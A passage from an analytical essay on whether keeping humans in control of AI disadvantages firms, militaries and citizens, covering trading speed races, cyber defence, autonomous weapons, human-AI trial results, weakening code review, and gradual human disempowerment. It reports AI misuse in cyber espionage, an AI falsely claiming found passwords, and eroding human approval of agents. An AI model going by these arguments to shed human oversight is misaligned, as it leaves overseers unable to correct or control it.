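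The sisters' loyalty to their father's supplier may well pay for itself, because other suppliers will hear of it and give them better terms, as Millidge would expect. It is harder to justify the interviews this way. Some recruits may like meeting the owners, but a good AI could arrange a pleasant meeting too, and the interviews would still take up the sisters' time. If the neighbour's advantage is still 2 points a year when only a handful of firms like theirs remain, their firm will be outcompeted, as Bostrom described, however much variety survives elsewhere.

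## Arenas where speed decides: trading, cyber defence and war

A gap of two points a year would take decades to ruin the sisters, so they have time to save more or find customers who like the way they work. In some arenas, the settings in which principals compete, the slower side can lose everything at stake before anyone notices there is a decision to make. Securities traders, computer network defenders and soldiers work in such arenas, and they have let machines act alone for much longer than cabinet makers have.

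### The race for microseconds

In 1975 a small investor's order to buy shares took between several minutes and an hour to get from a broker's branch office to the exchange floor. Third Way's *The Need For Speed* cites a 1994 report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, for this figure. Today computers match nearly all buyers with sellers, and some professional traders compete mainly on how fast they react.

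Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, while funds that hold the same companies' shares trade on exchanges near New York. When the price jumps in Chicago, any offer to sell the fund at the old price is too cheap. Traders race to buy at the old price and sell at the new one, while the firm that posted the offer races to cancel it. This is called latency arbitrage. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so one firm wins even if they all saw the news at the same instant and have the same equipment. If five equally fast firms race, including the one that posted the offer, that firm will cancel in time only once in five, and it has to charge its other customers a little more to cover the loss.

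*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) summarises measurements of this trade by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim. In 2005 the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second). By 2011 it lasted 7 milliseconds, but the profit from each one had hardly changed. Firms had spent heavily to get faster, including $300 million on a single cable between Chicago and the New York area, but each firm's spending had mostly raised the speed its rivals needed.

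Their estimate of about $75 million a year covered only one trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured the wider race, using 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. Ordinary market data record only successful trades, but these messages also included failed attempts to buy or cancel, so the researchers could see who lost.

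The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Races accounted for about 22% of trading in these shares. The winner most commonly beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, at least 25,000 times as long. Light travels about three kilometres in 10 microseconds, so firms rent space beside the exchange's computers.

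The average race was worth only about £2, but with 537 races a day in each of 100 shares, the total comes to some £107,000 a day, or £27 million a year. The estimated annual total is about £60 million for the UK and about $5 billion for the world's stock markets. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined, and it is much less certain than the London results because it is extrapolated from nine weeks in one city.

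Speed decides the outcome in trading more than in almost any other arena. In Tullock's contest formula, the exponent r, which sets how strongly an advantage raises the chance of winning, would be very large. The slightly slower firm wins about 4% of the time, and only because of random delays inside the exchange's computers. As a result, six firms won 82% of the races.

A person competing in these races by hand would lose every one, but she would lose very little money if she only bought shares now and then. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about half a basis point, or 0.005% of the value of what they trade. If the sisters put $100,000 of the firm's savings into shares, they would lose about $5, and they could take a fortnight to choose the shares. Large investors lose more, since ending the races would reduce their cost of trading by about 17%. Even so,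 a fund whose managers take their time choosing companies can survive quite well, provided it doesn't also try to make money by posting prices for others. Exchanges could also reduce the advantage of speed by handling orders in batches or delaying them slightly.

People still write high-speed trading programs, limit what the programs may buy and decide when to switch them off, but they do this before and after the races.

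### Two failures at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 an investment company wanted to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. It could have asked a broker to manage the sale or entered the orders by hand, but it used an algorithm. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, though a sale of that size would normally have taken as long as five hours.

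Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. High-speed traders bought the first contracts and soon began selling them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes them passing 27,000 contracts among themselves. By 2.45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, according to the regulators' account quoted in *The Flash Crash*. The Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by more than 600 points within minutes.

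A safety mechanism at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, prices recovered, and the algorithm went on selling into the rising market until 2.51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing is consistent with its claim.

Someone selling by hand would probably have noticed the falling price and stopped. An algorithm with a price limit would have stopped too, so the crash is stronger evidence against selling without such a limit than against delegation. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners, attributes the crash to no single cause, because bad news from Europe had made the markets nervous and buyers were already scarce.

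Knight Capital, a brokerage firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, eventually lost over $460 million because of a software failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, days earlier, a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held an old program, abandoned in 2003, which no longer stopped when it had bought enough because of a change made in 2005. When the market opened, 212 small customer orders set the program off, and it made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight's loss equalled roughly six years of the total profit that Budish, Cramton and Shim attributed to the Chicago trade they studied.

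Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the emails weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Soon after the opening, senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The firm had no written rules for when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to repair Knight's system while it was still trading, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program there too.

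The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have prevented the failure. A few minutes of a colleague's time in July would have helped far more than any amount of attention on 1 August. Once the program was running, an automatic spending limit would have acted faster than any person. Knight relied on people to intervene during trading, when they could do little, without having had a colleague check the installation beforehand.

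### Defending a network while its owner is asleep

If an intruder gets into the cabinet firm's computers at two in the morning, the neighbour's AI can cut off the affected machine within seconds. The sisters' AI could do the same, unless they have told it to ask them first.

The time they would have depends on the intruder. The security company CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to others on the same network. The average was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest cases took less than a minute. Suppose the elder sister needs ten minutes to wake up and another 20 to understand what the AI is telling her. She would be a minute too late to stop the average intruder of 2025, and far too late to stop the fastest. The figures cover only attacks that CrowdStrike saw, and the company sells protection against them, but the trend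 is plausible.

Such speeds are not new and do not require AI. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. Nobody could have approved a response in that time. But Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, so the human decision that mattered was whether to install it.

AI changes who can operate at this speed and for how long. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation. Some outside researchers complained that the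 report gave too little evidence to check its claims. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of cyber task an AI could complete unaided had been doubling about every eight months. It measured length by the time a human expert would need, so the estimate shows how much an AI can do alone and is only an indirect guide to its speed.

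The spies kept people in the important decisions and don't seem to have suffered for it. They had good reason to check the AI's work, because it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. An attacker can also tolerate delay, since he chooses when to start and usually loses only time by pausing. A defender has to be ready at every moment and may lose the network if he pauses for an hour. Requiring human approval therefore mainly disadvantages the defender.

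This does not mean that defenders should hand over everything. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines one at a time. The company had built its system to send updates to everyone quickly because attackers are quick. Afterwards it promised to release them in stages, a check similar to having a second technician review Knight's eighth server.

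Disconnecting one laptop over a false alarm does little harm, but shutting down a whole business can do a lot, and people have kept that decision for themselves even under attack. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a control-room employee at Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel along the American east coast, found a ransom demand. About an hour later, the company had shut all 5,500 miles of its pipeline. Fuel stopped flowing for days, and filling stations ran dry. If software could order such a shutdown on its own, any attacker who could fool it could close the pipeline.

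So the sisters can let their AI isolate any single computer without asking, and require it to wake them before it shuts down the workshop. They would be deciding in advance what they want done at two in the morning. Most firms lose little by this, because hardly anybody values approving the isolation of a laptop for its own sake. The choice is harder for a hospital, where the right response may depend on which patients are connected to which machines at that moment. Someday even the larger decisions may be too urgent to wait for a person. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built one, and the argument is a warning about what AI might make possible.

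### Missiles, drones and lists of targets

The same three authors call AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command "increasingly essential" for military strength. They also say that keeping meaningful human control over such command is a problem with no clear technical solution. Armies have faced a version of this problem for decades, and the time they have to decide varies widely between kinds of fighting.

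Missile defence leaves the least time for a person to decide. People in the Israeli town of Sderot have about 15 seconds to reach shelter from a rocket fired from Gaza. Guns that protect warships against incoming missiles can detect, track and fire by themselves, though a sailor can stop them. The US Department of Defense revised its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also recognises how little time missile defence allows, and exempts human-supervised defensive systems of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. A country that insisted on deliberate approval of every interception would lose ships and towns in the first exchange.

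Supervision under such conditions gives people little control. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide. Ten days later another Patriot killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Like the staff at Knight, the operators were present and formally in charge, but had little to go on except what the machine showed them.

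Pilots in Ukraine steer small drones by video, and the enemy often jams the signal just before the drone arrives. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with software that takes over for the last stretch, after the pilot has picked the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. On those figures, an army that kept its pilots in control to the end would need about five times as many drones to hit as many targets. The pilot still chooses the target but can't call off the attack in the last few hundred metres if a civilian walks into view. Jamming also gives armies a reason to hand over control earlier.

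Choosing bombing targets is slower work, and there is less reason to hurry because buildings do not move, but machines have cut the time people spend on it too. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing six intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. At that pace, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in 26 working days. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, the real selection had already been made by the time they approved a target, roughly as Ji describes happening when people accept a ranked career.

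An American officer described a milder version to Bloomberg in 2024. He said he could approve 80 targets an hour with the help of the army's Maven system, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

Commanders argue that the faster side can strike before the other has moved or taken cover. General John Murray, who then led the US Army's modernisation command, said in 2021 that a person might have to make the first decision when defending against a swarm of drones, but he doubted that any human could keep up afterwards. His case is good where the weapons are fast, but it is much less clear that faster decisions win whole wars. In Ukraine both sides automated quickly for years and neither won decisively, because each copied the other and the supply of shells and soldiers mattered at least as much.

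### What a person might stop

The laws of war rely on human judgement. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Weighing a family's lives against a weapons store is hard to reduce to a rule, and a court can try an officer who does it recklessly but can't usefully try software. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, recalls a little girl with a herd of goats who circled his team's position in Afghanistan, apparently reporting it to the Taliban. As he understands the law, they could have shot her, but none of them considered it.

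People may also stop a crisis from growing. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense and reported a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. In a 2020 war game by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the American military, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. One war game is weak evidence, but the same mechanism, machines reacting to each other, emptied the futures market in 2010.

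The strongest evidence against relying on people is also from a warship. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but under stress several of the crew came to believe it was descending to attack. A machine acting on the correct data might have done better. Petrov had several minutes, a reason to doubt the satellite warning that was independent of the satellites, and nobody firing at him, whereas the captain of the Vincennes was already in a skirmish with Iranian gunboats. Human judgement seems to be most useful when people have time and some information of their own, so shortening the time to decide loses much of its value even if a person still makes the final decision.

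### Which features punish slowness

Trading races and missile defence are both extremely fast, but a restrained principal can easily tolerate the first. This is partly because winner-takes-all contests endanger slow principals mainly when they are few and large. The fastest firm takes the whole prize in each trading race, but each race is worth only £2, and slower investors pay a small charge instead of being ruined. Speed matters less in selling kitchens, where a buyer may compare four firms for a month and a firm that quotes a day later seldom loses the order.

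Even where speed decides, people may have time to object. A patent office gives the whole patent to whoever applies first, but inventors take months to prepare an application and can challenge a rejection in court. After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, though only hours later. When a mistake can't be undone, as with a missile strike, people have to make any judgement beforehand, in the instructions they give the system.

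Irreversible losses are the worst of these features because they turn a brief setback into a permanent change in who holds influence. They are also the one feature a principal can sometimes address alone. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that people cannot meaningfully control an AI that thinks far faster than they do, and wants legal and technical limits on its speed. Those limits would need everybody's agreement, but the sisters can keep copies of their drawings and accounts on an offline disk and test every few months that they can restore them. If an intruder got past their AI, they would then lose a few days' work and could still take their time deciding whether to shut the workshop. A ship's captain cannot prepare in the same way, because a lost crew cannot be restored.

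## Arenas where judgement, property and votes decide

People who need a medical specialist or a lawyer are used to waiting, as kitchen buyers are. Where customers are this patient, a principal loses little by being slow and may gain if the people she keeps improve the result. Researchers have tested many times whether people do improve results.

### When adding a person helps

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone. When people were better than AI, combining the two raised performance by 0.46 over people alone, and when AI was better, it lowered performance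 by 0.54 compared with AI alone. The combination lost most on tasks that involved choosing between options and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

A competent person can make an AI's decisions worse by overruling it. Suppose an AI picks the right one of two diagnoses 90% of the time, a doctor does so 75% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in 30% of cases, and the AI will be right in three-quarters of those. If the doctor overrules the AI in a random half of the disagreements, the team will be right 82.5% of the time, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. She improves on the AI only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it, so she has to know when her own judgement is better.

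Later trials used stronger AI, and their results depended heavily on how people and machines divided the work. Sweden normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, researchers assigned half of them to a system in which AI scored each scan, sent most scans to one radiologist and sent the riskiest to two. Results published in 2025 showed that the new system found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. The final report, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, found that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were discovered between screenings, compared with 1.76 under the old system, which was enough to conclude that the new system was no worse. A radiologist still looked at every scan in both groups, so the trial did not measure how much the one remaining radiologist contributes.

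In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors difficult treatment decisions. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who could not, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so the doctors added little to its performance.

Ordinary people gained much less from the same kind of help. In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. The language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever they normally would. Participants often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave them a mixture of good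 and bad suggestions.

Doctors can also trust AI too much. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to use AI scored about 73% when some of a chatbot's advice contained deliberate mistakes, and about 85% when none did. It may be safer to let the person decide first and have the AI warn of possible mistakes. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, tried this in a trial covering almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had the warning software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, as judged by doctors who later read the records. The trial did not show that patients recovered better, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

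Legal work has fewer good trials. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had 127 law students complete six realistic tasks with and without AI. AI raised the students' productivity by 34% to 140% on most tasks. The trial didn't test AI working alone, so it shows how much productivity is lost by refusing AI but not how much is lost by keeping a lawyer.

All these trials tested models that are now at least a year or two old. If the pattern in the pooled experiments holds, people will improve fewer decisions as AI gets better, and mainly where they know something the AI doesn't, such as that a patient always plays down her pain. A clinic that gives its doctors the final say probably already loses some accuracy in cases where all the relevant information can be written down. But its competitors can't exploit this quickly, because most countries require a licensed doctor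 to take responsibility and patients can rarely tell which clinic is more accurate.

### More code than people can read

Software companies have no such protection. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, and traditionally a colleague reads each one before the company accepts it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year.

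They roughly managed it in ten months, with the average active developer going from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. Part of this rise may have had other causes, so the researchers compared developers who took up AI with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the code and 12% in parts begun before 2022, where it might have been chance.

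The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Reviewers also commented less, on 21% of pull requests at the end compared with 39% at the start, and approved about half without comment throughout. An approval without comment may reflect a careful review or one done only as a formality.

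These figures give a rough estimate of what a restrained competitor would have lost. Suppose it had the same programmers and its reviewers completed as many reviews, but it still required human review of 89% of changes. It would have accepted about 24% fewer changes than this company did. If it had required written comments on 39% of changes, it would have accepted about 46% fewer. Both estimates assume that its reviewers had no spare time.

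It is less clear whether the competitor would have lost customers. He and colleagues counted changes but could not measure how useful those changes were. They found no sudden fall in quality, since the share of changes that the company had to undo stayed flat, but damage to a program's structure can take years to show. They also treat the company's gains as an upper bound, because they regard it as close to an ideal case, with no limit on spending on AI tools. The competitor would have understood more of its own code, which could help a great deal when something broke.

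Human review of code may be weakening too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The difference disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors labelled "fleet operators" in the study, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, even on code that showed no sign of AI use.

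People still seem to be useful in research, where somebody has to decide which question to ask and whether the answer is good. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and OpenAI evaluated its own system. Still, a laboratory that removed its researchers today would probably do worse work. OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated researcher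 by March 2028. If it succeeds, a laboratory that still reserved some research for people would face the slowdown that Tadepalli's model implies.

### Customers who want a person

Some customers also have process-dependent values. They care who built the kitchen, and the sisters can charge them for it. In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer found that people would pay up to 17% more for a product described as handmade, partly because they felt it contained love.

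People's preference for human work often depends on knowing that a person did it. When Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed poems to people who rarely read poetry, the readers could not reliably tell AI poems from famous human ones, and rated the AI poems higher. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, sent more than 6,000 people sympathetic replies written by AI. People found the replies more supportive when told that a person had written them, and many would rather wait for a human reply than get one from a chatbot at once. A business that sells human attention may therefore lose nothing by being slow, but it needs a way to prove that a human is there. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as "Human Authored" in 2025 for this reason.

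The evidence from customer service is weaker. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. A year later its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, though AI still handled most conversations.

A fixed percentage premium would not protect the sisters for long if machines made competing kitchens much cheaper. Suppose a kitchen costs them $18,000 to make and their neighbour sells hers for $20,000. With a 17% premium they can charge $23,400 and make $5,400 on each kitchen. If the neighbour's AI brings her price down to $10,000, the same premium lets them charge only $11,700, and they lose $6,300 on each one. To break even they would need customers willing to pay 80% more than the neighbour charges.

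Some customers already pay far more than 80% extra for a tailored suit or a seat at a concert they could stream. Plenty of people still watch human chess players, although any phone can beat them. Cheaper machine-made goods would also leave everyone with more money to spend on other things. So a sector of human work could grow richer while its share of total output shrank.

Carlsmith doesn't think any of this is a long-run answer. He expects human workers to be uncompetitive at almost all work once technology matures. He is impatient with the reply that everyone will want a human priest or poet, because it assumes that humans will still have the money to pay for one. He seems right that the premium cannot support human influence by itself. The sisters' best customers may be dentists and lawyers, who will stop buying handmade kitchens if AI takes their incomes. Selling human work to other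 humans keeps money circulating among them but brings in none from the parts of the economy that machines run. Whether the customers stay rich depends on what they own and how they vote.

### Votes, titles and lawsuits

The law protects voters and property owners from having to compete on speed by setting rules about who may decide. Each voter gets one vote on a fixed day, whether she thinks for five months or five minutes. The sisters own their workshop building whether or not they have looked at the deeds this year, and their neighbour can't acquire it by acting quickly, because she needs their signature.

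Courts slow down the faster side as well. A person sued in an American federal court usually has 21 days to answer, however quickly the other side prepared its claim. But if she misses the deadline, she can lose without a hearing. An opponent whose AI writes a hundred motions in an afternoon may file more than she can read, so a slow litigant needs at least enough AI to read the filings.

Owning property secures the property itself, but not the owner's share of total wealth. If the neighbour's wealth grows by two percentage points a year more than theirs, the sisters will still own all of their building, but their share of total wealth will shrink. Some property does better than that. Nobody can make more land in their town, so the land under the workshop may become more valuable as the neighbour and others get richer, even if the sisters do nothing.

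People who work more slowly than AI still keep their votes, but other people's AI may influence how they use them. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for particular candidates in real elections. On a 100-point scale, the chatbots moved opposing voters in Canada and Poland about ten points towards the candidate they argued for, and likely Trump voters in the United States about four points towards Kamala Harris. The participants had agreed to the conversations, and opinions formed in an experiment often fade.

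Voting also protects slow people only if there are enough of them to win. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises this as a difficulty for the strategy-stealing assumption. A careful minority could use AI to keep its share of the world's wealth, but if a majority vote decided how to use the stars, the minority would lose, and copying the majority's strategies would not help.

### Whether the protections depend on being needed

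*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that votes and property titles have protected people largely because governments and firms needed people. It distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because the economy, culture and the state depend on their participation. An employer who treats people badly enough runs out of workers, and a government that does so runs out of taxpayers and soldiers.

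AI would weaken the second kind of influence by replacing the participants. A state that drew its revenue from automated companies and relied on machines to keep order could ignore its citizens without losing much. Whoever held economic power could shape what people read and which laws passed, and the resulting laws and beliefs would favour further automation. This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues think it could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which they call an existential catastrophe.

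One of them, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, described the later stages in an interview with Wiblin. Wiblin asked why owning the AIs and receiving the profits wouldn't protect people enough. Duvenaud agreed that such protections were worth setting up, but he regards liberal democracy as a historical aberration that arose because states needed free and educated citizens to compete. He also expects AIs eventually to outbid people for land and energy, and thinks people might come to see feeding humans as a waste of resources that could support many more digital minds.

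History gives the argument some support. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men, and to many women, in 1918, after a war that had needed both in enormous numbers. Some oil states come closer to the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear, because their governments live on oil sales and need little from their citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross (2001) found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found no such general effect. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards. So losing the need for taxpayers does not by itself destroy the protections, at least where they are well established and the government still needs its people as workers.

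Retired people are another encouraging example, because they keep their savings and often have more political weight than the young, even though their labour is worth little to the state or to employers. But they live among people whose work the economy does need, many of whom are their children or expect to retire themselves. Every society so far has needed some people's work, so the argument has not been tested directly.

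*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed published criticism. Its main objection is that humans would still receive income after their wages disappeared. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever is left. On this view, influence would pass to a small number of people, which is bad, but humanity as a whole would keep it. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times more likely than a future in which every human loses power even though AI does what its developers intend.

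The essay also asks how the people at the top would lose control, since the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have truthful advisers and a strong interest in not being replaced. They would be few enough to strike a bargain, and a slow process would give them time to notice. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves it more than she directs it. In Britain, officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. An AI loyal to the tax office would serve the institution without making the king any better off.

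Another reader objected that British kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to the others. The history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss. This is a fair point against the example, but the commoners could threaten a revolt, which would be harder for a population facing automated police.

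Another reply was that leaders might accept a deal in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI then does as it likes with what they leave. Each person who takes such a deal gains an advantage now, which puts pressure on the rest to do the same. This is a more convincing account of how everyone could lose than one in which leaders fail to notice the danger, because it could happen even if everyone involved saw where it led. The restrained principal, who declines the deal, would be at a disadvantage in the meantime.

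Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the sociological criticism that the feedback in these scenarios always makes matters worse, as if nobody would organise, strike, vote or riot while losing everything. He expects conflict to interrupt or reverse the trend, possibly starting before the technology is ready, because people would act on what they expected of it. His criticism makes a smooth decline less likely, but it does not show that people would win, and strikes will achieve less as employers need workers less. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people well enough to correct themselves. If that assumption is wrong, their proposed remedies may be wrong too.

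One weakness of the ownership objection is that people have to own the right things. One reader pointed out that when the essay appeared, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI or Anthropic because the companies were private. Somebody who relied on ordinary savings would have missed much of the growth. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and a person who lives entirely on investments, unlike a worker, cannot earn back lost savings. The objection holds up as a claim that human owners will exist, but it is much less reassuring to anybody who doesn't expect to be one.

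Kulveit and colleagues therefore make a stronger case that people who live by their labour would lose than that all of humanity would. The sisters have some protection because they own a firm and a building, whereas the joiners they employ have only their wages and their votes. A joiner would lose his bargaining power just as surely whether he let an AI run his whole life or kept every decision to himself, so restraint would not be the cause of the decline they describe. People whose protection depends on being needed have reason to use their votes while they are still needed, for example to secure a share of the capital.

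### How soon each arena punishes restraint

The table ranks arenas by how soon and how strongly restraint puts competitors at a disadvantage. AI research comes second, even though people still help there, because a laboratory that fell behind could fall further behind with each generation of AI.

| Rank | Arena | When restraint starts to cost | How strongly | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing software | Already | Perhaps 24–46% fewer accepted changes, of unknown value | He and colleagues: one company, close to the best case for AI |
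| 2 | AI research | Possibly within a few years | Potentially the most, since gains compound | OpenAI's own report and two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues, in which people were still needed |
| 3 | Diagnosis from written cases | Already in accuracy, later in lost patients | Moderate, while the law requires a doctor | The pooled experiments of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone; the trials by Goh and Bean |
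| 4 | Legal work and lawsuits | Already for those who refuse AI; unknown for those who keep a lawyer in charge | Large for refusing AI, limited by court deadlines | Schwarcz and colleagues: law students, no AI-only group |
| 5 | Human-made goods and human service | When machine prices fall far below human costs | Slight at first, then enough to close most firms | Premiums of up to 17% for handmade goods; Carlsmith's long-run argument |
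| 6 | Property | Over decades, if faster owners grow faster | A shrinking share, but no loss of the thing itself | The law of ownership; the dispute between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics |
| 7 | Elections | Not at all for slowness | None directly, though AI can sway voters and governments may come to need them less | The rule of one vote each; Lin and colleagues; mixed evidence from oil states |

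## Choosing how much to hand over, and checking that people still decide

Even a software company, which falls behind competitors when it is slow, can have people read only the risky changes, or check a few after customers have started using them. Others who delegate to AI can also choose how much to review for each kind of decision.

A principal can approve every action, approve only the exceptions, check a sample afterwards, set aims and limits, or keep only the power to replace the system. The costs of these options differ greatly. If a public agency used AI to decide 10,000 housing benefit claims a day, and an official needed five minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 100 officials working eight hours a day on nothing else.

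### From approving everything to replacing the system

If officials approve every decision, the work takes 50,000 minutes a day, or about 104 officials. The AI then cannot settle any claim without a person's consent. This suits citizens who want a person to decide their case. It also suits principals who rule out certain methods, because they can stop a forbidden step before it happens. It does less for someone who values doing the work herself, since the AI has already prepared the answer.

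People who have to approve everything tend to stop reading what they approve. Programmers see this with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and may ask permission for each. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with these agents and found that weak human review had contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, someone who approves a short command to run an installation script also approves whatever the script contains. Reports of problems can't show how often approval works. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure, so a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue more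 than trust in the agent.

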